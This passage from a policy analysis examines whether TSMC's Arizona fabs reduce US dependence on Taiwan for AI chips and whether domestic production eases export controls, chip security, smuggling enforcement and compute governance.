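The 5 percent figure is about double Phoenix's present share of advanced wafers. The 22 percent figure comes from TrendForce's forecast of American capacity in 2030. It stands in for a forecast of AI chips made in Arizona, which nobody has published. Given the packaging dates above, the first row applies to a blockade in 2027.

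The example is too pessimistic in assuming that all production outside Arizona stops, since Samsung and Intel would carry on, and in ignoring finished chips already in warehouses. It also assumes that the stoppage lasts a full year. A 20-week stoppage, the length of the CSIS games, would leave 74 percent of the expected stock if the fabs restarted immediately afterward. The example is too optimistic about Arizona in assuming that installed chips never fail, that packaging and memory are always available, and that a Phoenix wafer yields as much computing power as a newer one from Taiwan.

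Phone-chip capacity is the largest reserve for AI chips. On the central estimate in the previous section, Apple's chips take about 54 percent of the Phoenix line. Switching all of that capacity to AI chips would multiply AI wafer output by about 2.2, even if AI already had the rest of the line. A 5 percent share of planned output would become 11 percent, and the stock after a lost year would rise from 37 to 41 percent of plan. The equipment is the same, so the switch is technically plausible. But Apple would have to give up its Phoenix wafers, new wafers would take around three months to pass through the fab, and the extra dies would need extra packaging and memory.

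### Can the United States do without Taiwan?

In *Silicon Island*, written around the time of the 2024 election, Reinsch and Whitney conclude that diversifying away from Taiwan altogether "is not feasible". They argue that Taiwan's skilled workers, suppliers and equipment are too concentrated to copy at scale, and that American fabs cost more to build and lack workers. They advise Washington to do three things together: support Taiwan's own production and defense, bring more Taiwanese companies into American industry, and back those companies' investments in countries such as Germany, Japan and India.

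Taiwan's representative office in Washington, its de facto embassy, funded the brief, according to CSIS. The recommendation to protect Taiwan's industry and put less weight on reshoring serves the funder's interests, so it deserves more scrutiny than the description of the supply chain. That description has held up fairly well. TSMC has roughly quadrupled its Arizona plan since the brief came out, but it is still expanding in Taiwan.

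Still, "altogether" sets a high bar, because some needs are small and, as the example above shows, even a partial supply has real value. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a best case in which the United States makes enough chips at home for its key national security uses. Weapons need far fewer advanced wafers than AI data centers do, so Phoenix could meet that goal long before it could sustain the growth of AI. Pollard and Brown favor reshoring for resilience, and their case is strongest for national security uses and much weaker as a promise that OpenAI or Anthropic would keep receiving new chips.

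Investment in other countries would help with some crises more than others. A Japanese N3 fab could supply American customers during a quarantine or a limited blockade, but it would be a poor backup in a war that reached Japan.

### The closing window

In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (August 2025), Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) worry about the years before Arizona is ready. They think the United States is unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

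They argue that the American lead in AI rests largely on chips from Taiwan, and that export controls already deny China the best of them. An attack that stopped production in Taiwan would therefore hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. Beijing would gain less of an advantage from such an attack as Arizona's output grows. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to pull decisively ahead in AI, they would have a reason to attack while the damage would still be large.

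Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also note that Xi Jinping has told the Chinese military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, that the Communist Party holds a congress late that year, and that both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028.

They also give reasons for doubt. Taiwan's status is above all a political question for Beijing, and AI would be only an added incentive. China's economy is fragile, and corruption scandals and a lack of combat experience raise questions about its military. China's leaders may also think talk of human-level AI is overblown. Chinese developers are putting much of their effort into applications such as robotics, and outsiders can't tell what Xi believes about AI timelines.

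Some dates have moved earlier since August 2025. N3 production in Phoenix is now due in 2027, and Amkor's schedule would allow the first advanced packaging in Arizona in 2028. A complete American production chain could therefore exist before 2030, but it would be small and probably limited to N4 and N3. The forecast of "no meaningful independence before 2030" still looks about right for AI chips.

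The mechanism is less convincing than the date. In the lost-year example, an attack leaves American developers with 67 percent less stock than expected if Arizona supplies nothing, and 52 percent less if it has a 22 percent share. Beijing's potential gain shrinks slowly as Arizona's share grows, with no obvious year in which the window closes. The growth rate matters just as much. If production grows by a factor *g* each year, a full year's cut leaves 1/*g* of the expected stock. If output doubled instead of tripling, the loss would be 50 percent even with no supply from Arizona. A slowdown in the AI boom could therefore reduce Beijing's potential gain slightly more than TSMC's entire Arizona expansion up to 2030.

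Beijing would also have to accept losses from the attack itself. Cancian and his co-authors found that a blockade was not a low-risk option for China, whose losses were often higher than America's. A government might still take that risk for Taiwan, but it seems less likely to do so mainly to set back American laboratories by a year or two, particularly when the chips already installed would keep working.

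### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan worry instead that TSMC Arizona will succeed and weaken the "silicon shield", the deterrence and foreign support that Taiwan may gain because the world needs its chips. The Council on Foreign Relations reports a fear that Washington will have less incentive to defend the island once the United States no longer needs those chips. Lutnick's talk of making the United States "self-sufficient" added to that fear. Wu Cheng-wen, head of Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, has insisted that Taiwan won't let its chip industry be hollowed out.

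The fear has some basis in the American debate. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, argued at the CSIS launch that the United States should keep its military out of a blockade. Kavanagh acknowledged the semiconductor problem but said "those are things that you can invest around". Taiwanese critics expect to hear very similar reasoning more often as TSMC's Phoenix site grows.

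But one member of that panel, Mackenzie Eaglen of the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, cared less about Taiwan's economic value, including its chips, than about what China would do next if it could redraw borders unopposed. A fab in Phoenix does little to change Taiwan's importance to people who reason this way.

Reshoring might make the United States more likely to defend Taiwan. The Council notes that Washington does not want to be unable to fight over Taiwan because it lacks chips for its weapons. A president with a secure domestic supply would have less to gain from defending Taiwan's fabs but could sustain a long war more easily.

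Nobody can measure how much the shield has deterred China so far. Scott Swift, a retired admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, complained at the same event that people credit whatever policy they pursued with deterring an attack, without checking why none came. His complaint applies equally to claims that Taiwan's chip industry has deterred one.

American dependence on Taiwan is easier to estimate, and it will not disappear soon. Even with 22 percent of planned output coming from Arizona, American developers would lose about half the computing power they expected to have in a year without Taiwan's supply. If American need protects Taiwan, most of that need will remain in 2030. Overconfidence is the nearer danger. An administration that mistook $265 billion of planned investment for working capacity might decide that it could manage without Taiwan, and then discover that it had nowhere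 to package the wafers made in Arizona.

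## How to judge the claim that domestic fabs make chip security and export controls easier

Praise for the Phoenix site's value to national security often suggests that it will make AI chips easier to control as well as easier to get. Export controls limit which chips companies may send abroad, and to whom. Chip security covers measures that protect chips from tampering or keep them away from barred users. The idea that domestic fabs help with both combines five claims:

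- American law applies more firmly to chips made in America.
- A domestic fab can screen its customers better and build in security features.
- Domestic production makes smuggling and misuse harder.
- Extra capacity softens the conflict between exports and home supply.
- A secure supply at home lets Washington tighten controls with less fear of Chinese retaliation against Taiwan.

Analysts seldom argue these claims outright. The claims about law, factories and smuggling rest on a general sense that American soil is easier to police. The claims about supply and leverage follow more directly from published work on the chip shortage and on Taiwan, though the point about Phoenix is mostly implicit there.

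### Jurisdiction

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has authority over all items in the United States and over American-made items anywhere in the world. Its rules therefore apply automatically to chips made in Phoenix, including after they are exported.

For chips made in Taiwan, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which treats some foreign goods as if they were American. The rule covers a good that meets two conditions. First, it was made directly with American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of American technology. Second, it is of a listed type or is going to a listed country or buyer. TSMC's chips easily meet the first condition because its fabs use American equipment and its customers use American design software. An AI chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with such software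 needs a BIS license if it is going to a Chinese customer, as the Compute Law Blog explains.

The rule already worked when TSMC's Phoenix fab was only a plan. In 2020 the first Trump administration used it to cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that year.

American production helps export controls most when it is unclear whether the controls cover shipments from abroad to a given country. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of licenses for AI chips going almost anywhere in the world. The same blog says it has been unclear since then whether the controls' worldwide scope will be enforced. BIS might therefore lack authority over a chip shipped from Taiwan to a third country. It would have authority if the chip were shipped from Phoenix, but it would still have to decide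 that exports to that country need a license.

Washington can also require companies to route foreign-made chips through the United States. In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the policy covers only exports from the United States. A testing lab headquartered in the United States must also review every shipment before export, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States first, which gives BIS jurisdiction over them.

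A Phoenix fab is still useful as insurance in case the foreign direct product rule stops working. The rule works because TSMC needs American tools and Taipei cooperates. If either changed, American inspectors could still enter the Phoenix site, and courts could order its managers to hand over records. That would help only with the chips made in Phoenix, which are a minority.

### Checks at the factory

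A foundry knows who orders each wafer, so it is a sensible place to stop a forbidden sale. TSMC failed to stop one involving Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo. TSMC cut Sophgo off and alerted the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. CSIS later reported, citing government sources, that Huawei had obtained more than two million such dies.

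TSMC's Phoenix fab would probably have accepted Sophgo's order too. TSMC already had a legal duty not to supply Huawei, but apparently didn't know that Huawei was the real customer. Its staff in Arizona would have had the same paperwork and design files as its staff in Taiwan. An American location might have sped up the investigation afterward, and perhaps made Sophgo more nervous about placing the order.

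BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due-diligence rule, which applies to foundries and packaging companies wherever they are. It presumes that any logic chip made at roughly 16 nanometers or below is a restricted AI chip, so Sophgo's order would have raised the same presumption in Phoenix as in Taiwan. As first issued, the rule let a foundry overcome the presumption if BIS had approved the designer, if the designer met BIS's conditions for an "authorized" designer, or if a trusted packaging company attested that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, too few for a leading AI processor. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrowed the options for chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

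Security features depend even less on the fab. Nvidia would put a lock or a location check into a chip's circuit layout or its firmware, and fabs in Arizona and Taiwan would print the same layout. Manufacturers usually write a chip's identity codes and secret keys during testing. The technology analyst Ben Thompson notes in *TSMC Risk* (Stratechery, January 2026) that Arizona's chips are tested and packaged in Taiwan.

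Domestic production reduces the chance that someone working for China tampers with a chip on the production line. The Pentagon has good reason to care about this risk in chips for weapons. But the protection is incomplete while packaging and testing remain in Taiwan, and domestic production does not stop untampered chips from reaching buyers that export controls are meant to exclude.

### Smuggling and remote use

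Most diversion happens after the first sale. In March 2026, American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The company's location in the United States did not prevent the alleged scheme.

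Chinese companies can also buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, described concerns that Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had acquired Blackwell chips without licenses. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance on a 2023 license requirement that depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, BIS did not order data centers to stop using chips they had already received without a license.

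Renting is simpler still, since a Chinese developer can use chips in another country over the internet. The November 2026 rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. The rule also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. All of this applies equally to chips made in Taiwan and in Phoenix.

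Congress is considering a more direct check on where chips go. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. One option, in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), is "ping-based location verification". A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip answers with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

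maximum distance ≈ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed it up. But the check doesn't show who is using the chip, so it can't detect a Chinese developer renting the chip remotely.

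The bill may not lead to such checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would let Commerce choose periodic on-site audits instead. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that operators could move smuggled chips before a scheduled visit and that Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The quoted text supports both points.

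By early December 2026 the act was close to passing but was not yet law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that it and two other chip bills might be added to the Senate's annual defense bill. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed the chip measures, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include them. Nvidia has already said it will require some cloud customers outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

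CNAS supports the act and wants to allow HBM sales only to approved chip designers, since only a handful of companies have a legitimate need for it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location verification, argues that it would let American companies export more chips. The group says that without it, BIS must choose between broad restrictions that drive buyers to Chinese alternatives and looser rules that allow smuggling. Verification might well make export controls easier, but that benefit would not depend on where the chips were made.

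### Supply

The supply claim has better evidence. While TSMC's lines are full, a chip made for China can displace one for an American buyer, and more capacity would ease that conflict.

Under the H200 rule, an exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders for any of its advanced chips or divert "global foundry capacity" from chips made on a similar or newer node for American users. The rule also limits exports of each product to half the volume shipped for use in the United States. This cap could allow up to one million chips, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), by Georgia Adamson and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. That many chips would give Chinese laboratories about four times the computing power that China's own chipmakers could supply in 2026.

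BIS did not explain how to check the certification, so Adamson and Fist propose a method. For chips already in stock, they ask whether any American customer would have bought them at the price offered to China. They find only weak public evidence that any would have. Combined sales of the H200 and its predecessor, the H100, fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock. But Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 each, less than the $30,000 to $34,000 that online sellers charged in the United States, so some American buyers might have wanted them at the Chinese price.

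New production takes capacity from American customers if three conditions hold:

1. Chinese and American orders compete for at least one manufacturing input.
2. At least one of the shared inputs is in short supply.
3. The inputs would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers.

IFP judges it highly likely that H200 production for China meets all three conditions in 2026. TSMC's 4-nanometer and 3-nanometer nodes share 85 to 90 percent of their tools, and about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Nvidia's reported switch of H200 capacity to Vera Rubin in March is good evidence for the third condition. Huang said later that month that H200 production was restarting.

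Adamson and Fist then estimate the cost from the memory each chip needs. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM, while Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, uses eight of the same kind. If memory makers cannot increase output, 100,000 H200s displace:

100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s

A B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200, so American buyers lose about 1.7 times (0.75 × 2.3) as much computing power as China gains. This is an upper limit, since memory makers can expand production somewhat.

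Extra wafers from Phoenix would not change that result, because memory sets the limit. Of the three main inputs, Phoenix can so far add to only one:

| Input | Shortage reported for 2026 | What Phoenix adds |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | Demand for N3 about three times capacity | N4 now, N3 from 2027 |
| HBM | All three major suppliers sold out | Nothing |
| Advanced packaging | Oversubscribed until at least mid-2026 | Nothing until its packaging plants open |

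The extra wafers also do not have to come from Phoenix, because the certification covers capacity worldwide. In peacetime, a new N3 line in Tainan would help American buyers just as much.

CNAS doubts that any company could credibly make the certification while all AI chips draw on the same limited manufacturing capacity. It treats every chip exported to China as one fewer for the United States and its allies. IFP's evidence supports this for newly made chips but does not clearly support it for old stock. CNAS recommends selling freely to allied countries, where American companies often run the data centers, and coordinating investment through Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain partnership. It also recommends more public money for researchers who can't afford chips because prices are high.

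Supporters of chip sales to China think refusing to sell is the greater risk. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, argued that effectively banning the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with the controls, would hurt American competitiveness and speed up China's efforts to supply itself. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, the Trump administration similarly expects H200 sales to raise American companies' market share while preserving the US lead in hardware. CNAS replies that Beijing is spending billions on domestic chips anyway and that hardware sales alone do not keep customers for long.

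Events in 2026 support parts of both arguments. Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s, so they clearly wanted American chips. But Nvidia halted production in March while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. China's government can limit its companies' dependence on Nvidia whatever Washington allows. Faisal reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December.

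More chipmaking capacity would not settle this dispute, and it could make export controls harder to maintain. If American buyers had all the chips they wanted, Congress could no longer object that exports leave them short, and chipmakers with unused production lines would lobby harder to sell to China. The case for controls would then rest entirely on the danger of giving China more computing power.

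### Leverage over Taiwan

China could respond to tighter export controls by putting pressure on Taiwan. The argument is that the United States could take that risk more easily if it depended less on the island. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument about the closing window comes close to this view, but they do not say that Washington should tighten its controls once the Arizona fabs are ready.

Beijing has other ways to retaliate. As they note, it has already answered American technology restrictions with export controls on rare earth metals and magnets, and a fab in Phoenix offers no protection against those. Fear for Taiwan's fabs may have restrained earlier decisions in Washington, but it did not stop BIS from issuing the November rule or congressional leaders from agreeing on the December bills, both of which came while AI wafers from Phoenix still needed packaging in Taiwan.

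Thompson thinks export controls on chips endanger Taiwan. In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025), he argued that China has "a powerful incentive to leave Taiwan alone" as long as it needs TSMC's chips. The controls weaken that incentive while American AI grows more dependent on the island. He proposed letting Chinese companies, including Huawei, order from TSMC and buy Nvidia's best chips. He would also tighten the ban on chipmaking equipment so that China could not easily replace TSMC with its own fabs. He accepted that this would "unleash China in terms of AI".

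He held this view just as firmly in January 2026. In *TSMC Risk*, he argued that China should depend "on not just U.S. chips but also on TSMC directly" and welcomed the decision to allow H200 sales. He added that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to put TSMC out of action.

Domestic fabs reduce what China could gain from attacking Taiwan, but they do not directly reduce what it would lose, which depends on how much it buys from TSMC. If the US government felt safer because of the Arizona fabs and restricted those purchases further, China would have less to lose from an attack.

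Thompson's proposal has serious weaknesses too. China's phone makers still rely on TSMC-made chips that the AI controls do not cover, so an attack on Taiwan would already harm China. Renewed access might not create lasting dependence, because Chinese companies could stockpile chips while their government kept funding domestic fabs. The gain to Chinese AI would be immediate and fairly certain, but nobody can say how much more the renewed access would deter an attack.

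Congress seems ready to follow Thompson's advice on chipmaking equipment but do the opposite of what he wants on chip sales. The December package includes the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

### One company to count chips at

Dependence on TSMC puts chip supply at risk, but it also makes compute governance easier, because a government that wants to count leading AI processors can start with one company's records. Compute governance means steering AI development through control or knowledge of the chips it runs on.

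Nvidia cannot know what TSMC would do with capacity that Nvidia gave up. Adamson and Fist of IFP therefore suggest that, in license reviews, BIS ask TSMC how full its lines are, whether other American customers would take the capacity, and when TSMC plans to convert older lines to newer nodes.

A count at the foundry is only a start. TSMC knew how many dies it had made for Sophgo, but not where they would end up. To find missing chips, a regulator would have to match TSMC's figures with packaging records, sales and checks on location:

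chips unaccounted for = chips packaged − chips still in stock − chips verified in place − chips known to be scrapped

A second TSMC site changes little about customer screening, since the same company takes the orders and checks the customers. BIS does gain a fab that it can inspect on its own authority, and it could use those inspections to test whether TSMC's records are reliable. The inspections will be more useful once Arizona has advanced packaging, because inspectors could then count and test finished AI chips there.

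A second manufacturer would matter more. Thompson argues that TSMC will build enough capacity only if Samsung or Intel becomes a real competitor, and that such competition is also the most likely way to reduce the world's dependence on Taiwan. BIS could apply its existing rules to Samsung and Intel, but it would have to reconcile records from three companies. A customer that one foundry turned away could also try another, so controls would depend more on all three applying the due-diligence rule equally well.
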